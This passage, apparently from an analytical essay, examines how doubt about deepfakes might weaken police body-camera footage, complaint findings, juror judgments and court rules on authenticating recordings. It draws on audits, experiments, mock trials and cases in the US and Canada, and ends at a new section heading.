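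These trials measured what officers did. There is little evidence on passive regulation, Rini's term for the effect of cameras on what people say. KVIA reported that the federal court monitor who oversees New York's police found that officers with cameras complied better with the rule requiring them to document stops. Before cameras, an officer who stopped someone for no good reason could leave the stop unrecorded. An officer can also put false information on the form.

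There is much better evidence that cameras changed findings about disputed events than that they changed what happened during them. If people lost trust in footage, complaint findings would probably suffer more than officers' conduct.

### Viewers disagree about the same footage

Even a video that everyone accepts as genuine may not settle a dispute. In 2001 a sheriff's deputy in Georgia, Timothy Scott, ended a high-speed chase by ramming the fleeing car. The 19-year-old driver, Victor Harris, crashed and was left paralysed. He sued for excessive force. Before a trial, American judges normally have to resolve disputed facts in favour of the side that wants the trial, and the lower courts did so for Harris. He maintained that he had endangered hardly anyone, but cameras in the police cars had filmed the chase.

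In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the US Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the deputy. The majority held that the video contradicted Harris so plainly that no reasonable jury could have believed him, and called his account a "visible fiction". Justice John Paul Stevens watched the same video and thought it largely supported the lower courts. He pointed out that those judges, who presumably knew Georgia's roads better, had interpreted the video differently from his colleagues.

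The Court put the video online, and three law professors, Dan Kahan, David Hoffman and Donald Braman, showed it to about 1,350 Americans for *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* (2009). Most viewers agreed with the Court, but Black viewers, people on low incomes, Northeasterners, liberals and Democrats were more likely to side with the driver. Kahan and his colleagues accepted that the Court's reading of the video was common. They objected that the justices had treated a recognisable part of the public as unreasonable, when a jury drawn from that public could have debated the question.

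Here the recording made the person with less status less credible. Harris would have had a trial if the only evidence had been his word against the deputy's. Whoever decides what footage shows has always held some of its power, and doubt about deepfakes wouldn't affect that power much, since nobody in the case claimed the video was false.

The position of the camera also affects how viewers judge an encounter. A body-worn camera points away from the officer, so the footage mainly shows the other person. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage* (2019), by Broderick Turner and colleagues, reports eight experiments in which more than 2,000 participants saw an event from either a body-worn camera or a dashboard camera. Those who saw the body-camera version thought the officer had acted less intentionally, apparently because he was less visible. The psychologist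 Daniel Lassiter had similarly found that viewers of filmed interrogations thought a confession more voluntary if the camera pointed only at the suspect.

A bystander usually films from the side and gets the officer in the picture, as Darnella Frazier did. If people came to distrust bystanders' videos but still trusted police videos, they would lose both a source of evidence and a view of the officer.

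### Cameras that are off, and footage that arrives late

Officers control when their body-worn cameras record. In 2025 the New York City Comptroller, the city's chief financial officer, published an audit, *NYPD's Oversight of the Body-Worn Camera Program*, which found no footage for 36% of more than 12,000 sampled incidents. Officers apparently did not have to record some of these incidents, so the figure overstates how often they failed to record. But in a further check of almost 8,000 recordings, officers had started late or stopped early in 18%.

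Penalties for improper use of a camera are light. Among the officers whom the New York police disciplined for it in May 2026, several received training or a warning, and one lost a quarter of a day's holiday. The officers' union, the NYC PBA, thinks the board makes too much of minor matters, including mistimed recordings. It complains that three types of allegation, often added by the board itself, made up 42% of the misconduct the board upheld in 2025. The union has a point about the statistics, at least. If the board upholds a complaint because the video shows that the officer started recording late, the figures will make it look as if video helped the complainant, even if it did nothing to settle her original complaint.

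Investigators also have to obtain the footage, and for years the New York police controlled how quickly they got it. At the end of 2018, the board waited an average of 20 business days for a response to a request. By July 2019 the wait had doubled, and at one point nearly 800 requests were outstanding. Brooklyn Eagle (2019) reported at least 18 cases that year in which the police said footage did not exist and it later turned up. In one of them, someone leaked the video to a newspaper after the police had told the board they did not have it.

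Delay can spare an officer any penalty, even when the video is convincing and the board believes the complainant. The law generally allows only 18 months after an incident to begin disciplinary proceedings. Two officers killed Kawaski Trawick in his home in 2019, and the police took more than 18 months to give the CCRB the footage. In 2024 the police department dismissed 890 cases in which the board had recommended discipline, saying the recommendations had come too close to the deadline. The department accepted only 30% of the board's recommendations that year. A new commissioner ended the practice in 2025, and the acceptance rate rose to 84%. The board was partly responsible for the delays, since another audit by the New York City Comptroller found that more than half of its full investigations took too long.

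Access has improved. In November 2019 the police agreed to deadlines and to let the board's investigators search for footage alongside police staff. The city's inspector general for the police, OIG-NYPD, argued in 2021 that the board still needed direct access. In June 2026 about a fifth of the board's 137 outstanding requests had been waiting for 90 days or more. Members of the public have a harder time getting footage. The comptroller's auditors found that the police took an average of 133 business days, more than six months, to grant or refuse their requests.

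### Would doubt about footage undo the change?

Nobody has yet directly tested the effect of doubt about recordings by following a complaints board that lost confidence in its footage. New York's early figures give a rough upper limit on that effect. If the board treated footage as worthless, and nothing else had changed since 2019, it might uphold about 13% of full investigations instead of 31%, and leave about half undetermined.

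The real loss would probably be much smaller. The board decides whether misconduct is more likely than not, and the bruised man's complaint met that standard even with a much weakened video. Most of the footage also comes from the police's own system, and an officer can hardly tell a complaints board that his own department faked a video of him. A complainant might claim that footage clearing the officer was faked, but the board could check the file's history and compare the footage with a second officer's.

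Investigators who partly doubt a video can still use it to find out which officers were there and who else was watching, and then interview them. Before cameras, the New York board could not identify 21% of the officers whom people complained about, and by 2024 this had fallen to 12%. Rules that make officers document stops would also remain in force, though officers might follow them less carefully if they no longer feared the camera.

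Expectations about footage are harder to predict. People now treat missing footage as suspicious. Newsday reported that in Suffolk County, east of New York City, officers failed to switch on their cameras in 83 of the incidents a civilian commission reviewed over one year, and that commissioners would not endorse findings that a complaint was unsubstantiated when the reason was missing video or sound. This suspicion puts useful pressure on officers, but only while people believe the video would have settled the matter. If they stopped believing that, an officer who left his camera off would have less to explain. Investigators used to footage may also be less willing than their predecessors to uphold a complaint on witness testimony alone, though there is no good evidence on this yet.

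Even if doubt affected all footage equally, complainants would lose more, because they have the burden of proof. An officer whom a video would have cleared might instead get an "undetermined" finding, which is unpleasant but normally carries no penalty.

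## When people doubt a genuine recording, what do they believe instead?

New York's complaints board has never had to decide cases while doubting most of its footage, so the evidence on what fact-finders would do comes from experiments, a mock trial, interviews with judges and a few public disputes. This evidence bears on the first two steps of the argument, that people give recordings less weight and that they then turn to testimony. People often doubt genuine recordings seen in isolation, but they seem to doubt them less when the recordings are part of a whole case. When they need help deciding, they tend to rely on an expert, a newspaper or a political side they trust, which is not always the highest-ranking speaker.

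### How well can people and software tell?

Pictures in everyday disputes are more likely to show damaged cars than politicians. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 genuine photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, and had six AI image generators each make a matching version of every photograph. They then asked 136 adults with no forensic training to judge 20 images each, half of them genuine. They also gave the whole set to four general-purpose AI models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and to three programs built to detect AI images.

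| Who judged | Genuine photographs called fake | Fakes caught | Fakes by Gemini 3 Pro Image caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 136 laypeople | 36% | 65% | 49% |
| Four general AI models (average) | 0% | 44% | 6% |
| Best of three specialised detectors | 2.5% or less | 9% | 11% |

The laypeople rejected 36% of genuine images, and viewers in Sarfraz and colleagues' study rejected the same share of genuine videos. The AI models never called a genuine photograph fake in 800 judgements, but they judged almost every image from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image to be genuine. People also found that generator's images the hardest to spot.

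When one of the AI models labels a photograph fake, that is strong evidence, because it almost never gives that label to a genuine one. A "genuine" label is weak evidence if the alternative is a fake from the hardest generator. Its likelihood ratio is then only about 1.06 (100% divided by 94%), which should move a fact-finder who was 50% confident that the photograph was genuine to about 52%. A layperson's verdict of "genuine" has a ratio of about 1.2, which should move the same fact-finder to about 55%. So someone with a genuine photograph need not worry much that software will label it fake, but the software can't do much to show that it is genuine either. Newer models may do better, though the generators have improved too.

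People did worst with receipts, calling 51% of the genuine ones fake. To explain why, they pointed to creases, warped paper and crooked text, which are all normal on a till receipt. Tuerkheimer described how suspicious listeners treat true testimony in much the same way.

More encouragingly, people who felt sure about a photograph were more often right, with accuracy rising from about 30% near the bottom of the confidence scale to 82% at the top. When people judge whether a speaker is lying, their confidence is almost unrelated to their accuracy. A juror who feels certain about a photograph therefore has better grounds than one who feels certain about a witness, though she will still be wrong nearly one time in five.

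These figures probably overstate everyday suspicion. Tan and colleagues told participants that some of the images might be fake, and showed the images without the testimony, documents and history that surround a real dispute. The participants were also online volunteers, and nearly all of them wrote their comments in Chinese.

Video seems no easier to judge. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) reports an experiment in which viewers' answers, brain signals and eye movements did not reliably distinguish real clips from fake ones. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, reports that Diel and colleagues pooled earlier studies of several kinds of media and found that people did not do significantly better than chance.

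### Do warnings make people doubt genuine video?

Chesney and Citron feared that teaching the public about deepfakes would help liars, and there is some evidence for this. *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*, by Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht, describes a study in which researchers told participants how well they had done at spotting deepfakes, hoping to reduce their overconfidence. The feedback did not make participants more accurate, but it made them more inclined to think that later videos were fake. Warnings don't make people good at spotting deepfakes either. PsyPost's *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes even with prior warnings* describes a British experiment with 1,093 people, in which even those who knew that a deepfake was present struggled to find it.

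Labels can mislead people too. LeeYouk summarises work by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, who found that labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims paired with those images. But the labels also made people more sceptical of true claims paired with labelled images, and more likely to believe false claims paired with photographs taken by people.

Better teaching may avoid some of this harm. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, short, simple lessons improved people's ability to tell fake images from real ones by up to 13 percentage points without reducing their trust in the real ones. So the harm comes from warnings that raise suspicion without teaching people a new skill. Unfortunately, these warnings are the easiest to give, as when a defence lawyer tells a jury that anyone can fake a video these days.

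### A mock trial about a real airstrike

To find out how jurors treat a video in a trial, a research project at Swansea University called TRUE staged a fictional war crimes case in London in September 2023. The judge was Sir Howard Morrison, who had sat on the International Criminal Court (ICC), and experienced barristers argued each side. Swansea University's *TRUE project holds landmark mock trial to test jurors trust* describes the case, in which prosecutors accused a Saudi air force pilot of bombing a street in Sana'a, the capital of Yemen, and then bombing it again while people were rescuing the injured. The defence said he had carried out a single strike on a different, military target, and that no civilians had been there.

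The prosecution relied on a real video from Twitter that seemed to show the second bomb landing during the rescue. Nobody knew for certain who had filmed it. Nick Waters, an analyst at Bellingcat, a non-profit that investigates events using online material, testified about how it had verified the video, and the defence cross-examined him. The researchers filmed the trial, showed it to mock jurors and analysed transcripts of their deliberations.

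Jenkins and colleagues report that the jurors generally accepted the video as authentic because they found the expert trustworthy. The jurors talked mainly about whether all the evidence together proved the pilot's guilt, and deepfakes were not central to their discussions. Their biggest worry about the video was that its maker was not there to testify. American courts once made a similar demand for testimony about photographs.

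This is evidence against the first link, at least in a well-run trial with an expert. But it is weaker than it looks. The defence had objected to the video mainly because its maker was unknown, so jurors who worried about that were responding to what they had heard. They might have discussed the video differently if defence lawyers had spent a day arguing that it was a deepfake. The trial also took place before the recent improvement in video generators.

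As for the second link, the jurors did turn to testimony, but it was an expert's. Waters held no public office, and he was there to help prosecute a member of a state's armed forces. His testimony carried weight because he knew how to check a video, which is a kind of status that doesn't automatically belong to the powerful.

### How international judges say they would decide

For the same project, McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen also interviewed 12 ICC judges, 11 of them still serving, between October 2022 and March 2025. *New evidence, new challenges* (2026) reports their views on "user-generated evidence", meaning recordings that ordinary people make on their own devices and that parties then use in legal proceedings. Nearly all the judges said it was important to know the source. One described this as "the first port of call". Another said that if the person who took the pictures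 comes to testify, "it's all down to the credibility of that person."

This is close to the predicted credibility shift, since a distrusted person's recording would count for little. But the judges mostly asked about bias. One wondered whether the source might be a journalist who had long written against one side, and such a journalist could be eminent. Nobody in the published interviews said that a general's footage deserves more trust than a farmer's.

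The judges also had ways to proceed without knowing the source. They mentioned checking the data stored with a file, using landmarks and shadows to work out where and when someone had filmed it, and calling an expert to explain these checks. One judge expected that no case would rest entirely on such recordings. Drawing on the interviews and the mock trial, McDermott Rees and Hausknecht (2026) conclude in *Judge and Jury Perceptions of Open Source Evidence* that both judges and lay jurors want other evidence to back up a recording and see expert testimony as crucial.

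The judges did not regard deepfakes as a major threat to such evidence, though some may have known too little about them to say. Three of the 12 had not come across the word "deepfake" before the study, and two of them learned it from the researchers' paperwork. One judge said phone videos from an earlier conflict in Mali could not be deepfakes because the people filming lacked the means, but expected footage from Ukraine to need much stricter checks. The interviews also rely on judges' own accounts of what they do. A judge who gives more credit to a senior officer's footage may not notice doing so, and is unlikely to mention it to a researcher.

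### Does calling a genuine video fake work?

Nobody in the mock trial tried to benefit from the liar's dividend, but politicians do, and researchers have measured what they gain. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) set out to re-examine the largest set of experiments on the question, in which Schiff and colleagues tested more than 15,000 American adults in 2021 and 2022.

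In those earlier experiments, participants either read about or watched a video of a real incident in which a former politician said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then saw an invented statement in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation or the video as a deepfake. The statement either stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days or accused the politician's opponents of a smear.

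When people had only read about the scandal, both kinds of statement raised support for the politician, by about 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. In the first experiment, 44% of those who saw no statement said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw one. People who had watched the video mostly believed it at the time, and three of the four tests found no gain in support among them. In the fourth, just after the November 2022 elections, the statement that blamed opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

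Grohmann and colleagues thought this conclusion was premature, partly because many participants had found the earlier videos familiar, and people tend to believe what they have seen before. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, one of two genuine clips of little-known American state politicians slurring their words during a speech. Each clip came with a claim that the politician had been drunk. Participants then read an invented reply that either apologised or called the clip a deepfake.

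People rated the politicians' leadership ability higher after the false deepfake claim than after the apology (4.39 and 4.07 versus 2.97 and 3.01 on a seven-point scale). Those who read the false claim were also more likely to think that someone had manipulated the clip. Even those who read the apology were unsure about one of the clips, rating it 4.09 on a scale where 4 meant "undecided", although the politician's reply had accepted that the video was real.

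However, a politician who lies may look better than one who apologizes simply because he hasn't admitted to anything shameful. The researchers did not include a group that saw no reply, so they can't tell whether the false claim works better than saying nothing. Consistent with this, their analysis found that only about 0.20 points of the claim's 1.22-point advantage, or a sixth, came from people believing the video was fake.

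The American experiments raise a similar doubt. In one, politicians who claimed misinformation did better than those who apologised, but not significantly better than those who simply said "I never said that". A fact-check rejecting the claim also erased the small gain from making it. Much of the liar's dividend may therefore be the long-standing benefit of denial, with deepfakes as a newer excuse.

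For the second link, the most interesting result is that the false claims also won over people from the other party. The gain among them was 0.17 standard deviations, which is substantial, though smaller than the 0.28 among the politician's own party in the version that blamed opponents. This suggests that a prominent person's denial has some influence on almost anyone when the accusation appears only as text. The researchers did not compare it with a denial from an unknown person, so we can't tell whether the politician's status contributed to the effect.

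### Readers who went back to a newspaper

Rini worried that people who lost faith in recordings would trust strangers less in general. They might believe nothing. In one online experiment, an edited deepfake of Barack Obama fooled few of its 2,005 viewers but left many unsure what to think, and that uncertainty reduced their trust in news on social media. General disbelief is a real possibility, but the trust people report doesn't always match how they act.

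*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports a study run with *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German daily. Early in 2025, 17,199 of its readers took one of two short quizzes. The first showed three pairs of pictures and asked which had been made with AI. The second showed genuine photographs and asked where they had been taken. Readers got 28% of the AI questions right, compared with 88% of the geography questions, so the first quiz showed them how easily they could be fooled.

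The AI quiz made readers more worried about misinformation, by 0.31 standard deviations, and slightly less trusting of every outlet the researchers asked about, including the newspaper. Yet among readers whose visits the researchers could track, daily visits to the newspaper rose by about 2.5% over the next three days, mostly because of people who already read it heavily. Five months later, readers who had taken the quiz were about a third less likely to have cancelled their subscriptions.

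Campante and colleagues use a simple model to explain how AI fakes can lower trust in a careful newspaper while making more people want to read it. Readers want accurate reports, and the model represents the error in each outlet's reports as a variance. Fakes add Δ to a careless outlet's error but only αΔ to the careful newspaper's, where α is between 0 and 1. Trust in the newspaper falls because it is less reliable than before, but its advantage over the careless outlet grows by (1 − α)Δ. If α is small enough, more people want to read the newspaper. For example, if fakes add 10 units of error and the newspaper's checks stop 7 of them, the newspaper is 3 units worse than before, but its advantage over a rival that checks nothing grows by 7 units.

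By this reasoning, an institution can gain from doubt even while people trust it less, as long as they trust the alternatives even less. A police force might gain this way too. But a newspaper benefits only if readers think it checks facts better than other sources do, which is close to Harris's view that people judge sources by their track records. A newspaper can also use its credibility to support either side, as the Associated Press did when it led with Darnella Frazier's video.

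About 94% of the participants in the experiment already subscribed to the newspaper, so it shows that worried people return to a source they like, but gives little evidence of how people choose a source in the first place. When the researchers surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people in February 2026, the rise in concern had disappeared, although the effect on subscriptions seems to have lasted. People may also read a newspaper more often without believing it over a stranger's video. The researchers plan to study partisanship next, which matters a lot in disputes about the police and the state.

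### Minneapolis again

*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines comments on AI-generated material about the war in Sudan. Only 10.3% of the comments mentioned AI. People generally distrusted the fakes, but mostly because the accompanying message clashed with their politics. Another 16.4% accepted the footage but rejected the story attached to it. One commenter accepted what the footage seemed to show but argued that it was legitimate for the army to use the buildings. The comments are about fakes rather than genuine recordings, and people who comment are not typical viewers, but the findings suggest that viewers may ask whose side a video helps before they ask whether it is real.

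A similar argument over genuine footage arose in Minneapolis in January 2026, less than six years after George Floyd's death. On 7 January a federal immigration agent shot and killed Renée Good in her car. Federal officials said that she had tried to run agents over, and Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, called her actions domestic terrorism. The city's mayor rejected the federal account after watching bystanders' video of the shooting. A recording from the agent's own phone then became public. Vice President JD Vance shared it as proof that the agent had fired in self-defence, while critics thought it showed the opposite. In polls, most Republicans called the shooting justified and the great majority of Democrats did not.

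On 24 January federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse. Officials said he had approached agents with a handgun and meant to kill them. Bystanders' videos showed him holding a phone, and an agent apparently taking the gun from him before the first shot.

AI images purporting to show the face of the masked agent who had shot Good led internet users to accuse uninvolved people, and an AI-sharpened still of Pretti's death spread so widely that a senator displayed it in the Senate. Still, the main argument was about what the strangers' videos showed, and few people in authority claimed that they were fake, even though the conflict with official testimony and the presence of demonstrable fakes ought to have favoured the liar's dividend. Several people had filmed each event from different angles, which makes such a claim hard to sustain, as Rini noted of the two videos that caught Corey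 Lewandowski.

The administration's supporters tended to believe the official account, even though nobody had discredited the footage, while its opponents tended to reject it. That fits what Kahan and his colleagues found when they showed Americans the car chase from *Scott v. Harris*, though the split over Good was much deeper. In disputes like these, party loyalty shapes how people interpret a recording they accept as real, so doubt about recordings would give partisans another way to reach a conclusion they were already close to. Doubt would matter more to people without strong loyalties, who had the most reason to be swayed by the video.

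### The experiment nobody has run

Of the possible fallbacks, giving testimony more weight because of the speaker's official rank has the least direct evidence behind it. The best-supported fallback in legal settings is expert testimony combined with other evidence, though this finding rests on one mock trial and a dozen interviews. In politics, the best-supported fallback is loyalty to one's own side. Readers of a good newspaper seem to return to it. In all these settings, people rely on a source they have some reason to trust, so whether this helps the police or the government depends on how many people trust them.

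But this evidence can't rule out the credibility shift, because none of these researchers varied both the doubt about a recording and the status of the person who contradicts it. A direct test would show people a genuine video of an arrest, and half would also hear a plausible claim that it was a deepfake. Within each half, some would read a denial from a police officer and others an identical denial from a civilian, such as a security guard. Participants could then open one further item, such as a medical report, a second witness's statement, an expert's analysis of the file or the officer's service record. Their choice would show what they turn to. Finally, they would estimate the chance that the complaint was true.

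Researchers would have to compare odds to tell whether doubt about a recording makes people defer more to officers. As the bruised man's case showed, an officer's status lowers a complainant's chances by more percentage points when the video is weaker, even if the fact-finder is no more deferential. If the officer's word halves the complainant's odds both with and without doubt, doubt has only exposed existing deference. If it halves them without doubt and cuts them to a quarter with it, doubt has increased deference. The complainant is worse off in either case, but more careful jury instructions might reduce the added deference, while the existing deference would need a remedy that makes recordings trustworthy again.

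The test would also need about 3,100 participants, roughly 17 times as many as Grohmann and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting that doubt increases the officer's advantage by a fifth of a standard deviation. Recruiting 3,100 people is expensive for a psychology department, though Schiff and colleagues recruited nearly five times as many.

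## How do courts treat recordings that might be fake?

So far, judges have rarely had to rule on recordings that might be fake. *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that only 15 of 931 American judges surveyed had faced a claim that an exhibit was a deepfake. In *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026), the Canadian litigator Emily Hazlett says the small number of reported cases is little reassurance, because nobody reports a fake that fools everyone.

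So far, judges have kept admitting recordings when the only objection was that fakes exist, which counts against the first step in the argument. But judges often rely on someone to vouch for a recording, so it still matters who that person is and whether anyone believes them.

### How a recording gets into evidence

Federal judges in the United States apply Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, and most states have a similar rule. Whoever offers a recording must produce enough evidence "to support a finding" that it is what they claim it is. The judge asks only whether a reasonable juror could find the recording genuine, and if so, she normally lets the jury see it. A judge who thinks there is a 30% chance that a video is genuine should still admit it if a reasonable person could put the chance above 50%.

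The simplest way to meet this test is to call a witness who saw the event and can say that the video shows it accurately. The friend who filmed the bruised man's arrest could do this. At this stage, the judge considers only whether a juror could believe her, which protects people whom officials tend to distrust.

A police officer's testimony may not be enough to authenticate a recording if the officer has no first-hand knowledge of the events it shows. In *State v. Manning* (2025), an Iowa assault case, a shop gave police the wrong time stamps for its surveillance video, and the detective noticed too late to get the right footage. The prosecution instead used a copy an officer had made by filming the shop's screen with his body-worn camera. According to Justia's *Iowa Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, the court held that the officer's testimony alone could not authenticate the copy, but that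 testimony from the victim, who had been in the fight, authenticated it up to "the second hit to the ground".

If no eyewitness is available, the party offering the recording can point to distinctive characteristics, such as a voice, a room or a scar, and to the circumstances in which it turned up. This method also depends on a person, because someone has to tell the court what is distinctive, though jurors can check some details themselves. Good fakes probably weaken this method most, since anyone with photographs of a room can put that room in a video.

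The person presenting a recording can also offer evidence about the system that made it, as banks do with film from their cameras, and a qualified technician can now often certify the process in writing. This kind of evidence relies on the credibility of an organisation's routine, which a police force has but the friend with a phone does not.

A judge can admit a distrusted person's video under the low threshold, but jurors then decide whether it is genuine and how much it proves. The other side can argue that it might be fake, and jurors may reject it because they dislike the person who filmed it.

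### A victim's word and a file of unknown origin

*Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes *State v. Amyda*, which the Iowa Supreme Court decided in October 2026. A woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the man's hand, and identified him as the defendant. Police never found the device that made the video and could not trace the file's history.

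In an Iowa sexual abuse case, the defendant argued that prosecutors needed a witness who had seen the abuse or could explain how the video was recorded. He also objected that the video was a copy and that AI can now produce convincing fakes. Iowa courts accept copies unless there is a genuine question about whether the original is authentic. The trial judge admitted the video, and a jury convicted the defendant of third-degree sexual abuse.

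The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, ruling that the woman's detailed testimony was enough to support a finding that the video showed what prosecutors said it showed. The defendant's lawyer had pointed to well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. The court acknowledged that fakes are a growing danger but held that speculation did not raise a genuine question about the video's authenticity.

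The woman could vouch for almost everything in the video except the abuse, because she had been asleep. She could hardly have accused anyone without the video, and prosecutors would have had a file from an unknown source if she had not testified. This is close to Rini's account, in which a recording supports a speaker whom people might otherwise doubt, but here the speaker's testimony also supported the recording.

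The outcome in *Amyda* depended on Iowa's low threshold for admitting recordings. Some federal courts have used a stricter test from 1974, which requires whoever presents a recording to give technical details, such as how the device worked and who operated it. In Iowa Court of Appeals (2024), the judges refused a defendant's request to apply that test, noting that Iowa had rejected it as early as 1978 and that "the foundational bar is low". Prosecutors in *Amyda* probably could not have met the stricter test, since they had no device to describe.

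The ruling's weakness is that a skilled faker who knew the woman could have reproduced her room and the tattoo. Her recognizing them is strong evidence that the recording wasn't faked by a stranger, but much weaker evidence that it wasn't faked by an acquaintance. The jurors could take that into account, and nothing Brown reports suggests that anyone had a motive to make such a fake.

### When the police supply the footage

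The approach that helped the Iowa woman also helps the police. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario man faced charges that included impersonating a police officer and assaulting an officer during a traffic stop. The officer's body-worn and in-car cameras had recorded the whole encounter. The accused suggested that the footage was altered or a deepfake, as part of a police conspiracy to frame him, according to CANTECH Law's *That's not me, that's a deepfake!* (2026). Justice Brock Jones accepted that deepfake technology exists and is improving, but rejected the claim because nothing supported it.

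This was surely reasonable on the evidence he had, since two recordings matched, although both cameras belonged to the police. The requirement for specific evidence is still harder on an accused person than on a police force, because someone who suspects the police of altering footage usually has to get the original file and its access logs from the police.

Other deepfake defences have failed too. A lawyer for Guy Reffitt, who was on trial in 2022 for his part in the attack on the US Capitol, suggested that images of him might be deepfakes, but the jury convicted him. In 2023 a powerful defendant, Tesla, tried a similar argument. The family of Walter Huang, who had died in a Tesla while using its Autopilot system, wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded remarks on how safely the cars drove themselves. Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that the remarks were genuine, arguing that Musk's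 fame made him a frequent target of deepfakes. Judge Evette Pennypacker provisionally ordered him to testify, reasoning that famous people could otherwise say whatever they liked in public and later disown the recording.

If judges had accepted Tesla's argument, the liar's dividend would have been larger for more famous speakers. Requiring evidence about the particular recording prevents that, at least when a judge makes the decision.

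### Two fabrications that came to light

In a civil case in California, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), the claimants had no lawyer and asked Judge Victoria Kolakowski to decide in their favour without a trial. She suspected that AI had created or altered at least nine of their exhibits. Two were videos supposedly of a woman named Geri Haas, in which her face showed little expression and the footage looped. The judge could compare them with another exhibit that seemed to show the real Haas, according to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025). Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* adds that the speaker's voice was monotonous and her mouth did not match the words.

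At a hearing, one of the claimants said some of the witnesses in the suspect exhibits were dead or that she could not contact them, according to extracts from the order published by EDRM. Judge Kolakowski, who had raised the alarm herself, ended the lawsuit. She caught the crude fakes partly by eye, and Hazlett worries about what will happen when fakes no longer have visible flaws.

In a more disturbing case in Texas, described in Brinsa (2026), *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, a confidential informant gave the federal government fabricated recordings of an event that never happened, and they were convincing enough for a grand jury to indict someone. Prosecutors later dropped the case without giving a reason on the public docket, and the truth came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI made the recordings.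 But Brinsa found no sign that forensic examination had exposed them, and the people who write the federal evidence rules learned of the case only because a judge mentioned it in a survey.

An informant with no official standing fooled the government, and someone else faced criminal charges as a result. The informant's usefulness to the prosecution may have given the recordings undeserved credibility, much as Juan Rivera's confession gained credibility because it was what the police wanted to hear.

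Fabricated evidence may be more common in private disputes. Ontario's Justice Presser said that invented evidence, such as threatening text messages generated by AI, is a growing concern in family cases (see Law Times' *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts*). Many people in family courts have no lawyer, so they may struggle to expose a fake.

### Who has to prove what?

American rule-makers have considered two changes, one for each kind of evidence that Maura Grossman, a law and computing scholar, distinguishes in Canadian Lawyer's *Professor Maura Grossman on how courts can confront AI-generated evidence* (2026). AI evidence is acknowledged when everyone agrees that a party used an AI system, for instance to sharpen a blurry image, and unacknowledged when the parties dispute whether a recording is genuine.

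Proposed Rule 707, which the federal judiciary published for comment in August 2025, covers evidence that is acknowledged to be machine-generated. Machine output offered without an expert witness would have to meet the reliability standards for expert testimony. The rule would not help a court decide whether a disputed video of an arrest is a deepfake.

Under a working draft of Rule 901(c), a person who calls a recording a deepfake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI had fabricated it. The person presenting the recording would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not genuine. The rule-makers have kept this draft in reserve. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, judges and lawyers have complained that new rules would be a burden, that rule-making moves far more slowly than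 the technology, and that AI is hard to define, and officials are close to shelving the whole project.

Some states have acted on their own. Since August 2025, lawyers in Louisiana have had to make reasonable efforts to check that evidence is authentic before offering it. The duty falls on people who could lose their licence, but it would not have covered the claimants in *Mendones*, who represented themselves.

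The main change in Canada is the Canadian Judicial Council's 2026 guidance for judges. The guidance is not binding and creates no new law, writes the defence lawyer Lee (2026) in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*. It advises judges not to accept a deepfake claim just because the technology exists, but also not to dismiss it without consideration. A claim needs independent support, such as unexplained edits, gaps in the file's history, a missing original or someone with a reason to fabricate the evidence.

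| Approach | What the presenter must show | What the challenger must show |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Rule 901 today | Enough for a reasonable juror to find the recording genuine | Nothing, if only arguing to the jury that it is fake |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | The same at first, then that it is more likely than not genuine | Enough evidence for a finding that AI fabricated it |
| Louisiana's 2025 law | The usual requirements, plus reasonable checks by the lawyer | Nothing new |
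| Canadian Judicial Council's guidance | Some evidence that it is genuine, preferably from someone who takes responsibility for it | Some specific support for the claim |

The draft rule would make the judge's own opinion of the presenter more important, even though it looks fair. If a judge sees a 40% chance that a bystander's video is genuine, and reasonable jurors could disagree, she should admit it under the current rule but would exclude it under the draft once the challenger had met the first requirement.

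Challengers with money may also find that requirement easier to meet. If a challenger runs a genuine photograph through ten detection programs that each wrongly flag 2.5% of genuine images, and their errors are independent, there is a 22% chance that at least one will flag it as fake. The Council warns judges to treat detectors only as an aid and to expect expert evidence about their methods and error rates. This would expose some selective use of detectors, provided the party presenting the photograph can afford an expert to reply.

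The Council also advises judges to ask who can vouch for a recording. A witness who says "I received this video from another person" can show that they have a file, but not that it is accurate. Judges may give such a recording less weight and look harder at where it came from. This is sensible, but it will count most against videos from anonymous bystanders. The Iowa woman had also received her video from someone else, and the court accepted it because she could identify what it showed.

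Canadian law gives police and company records an advantage, because the Canada Evidence Act presumes that an electronic record is sound if the system that stored it was working properly. The litigator Kelly Friedman told Mach that many deepfakes could pass this test. The Council seems to agree, since it tells judges that a working system doesn't prove authenticity and that storage logs can't show that the original content was real. A judge who follows that advice won't accept a police recording as authentic just because the force keeps good records.

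### Can cross-examination cope with a perfect fake?

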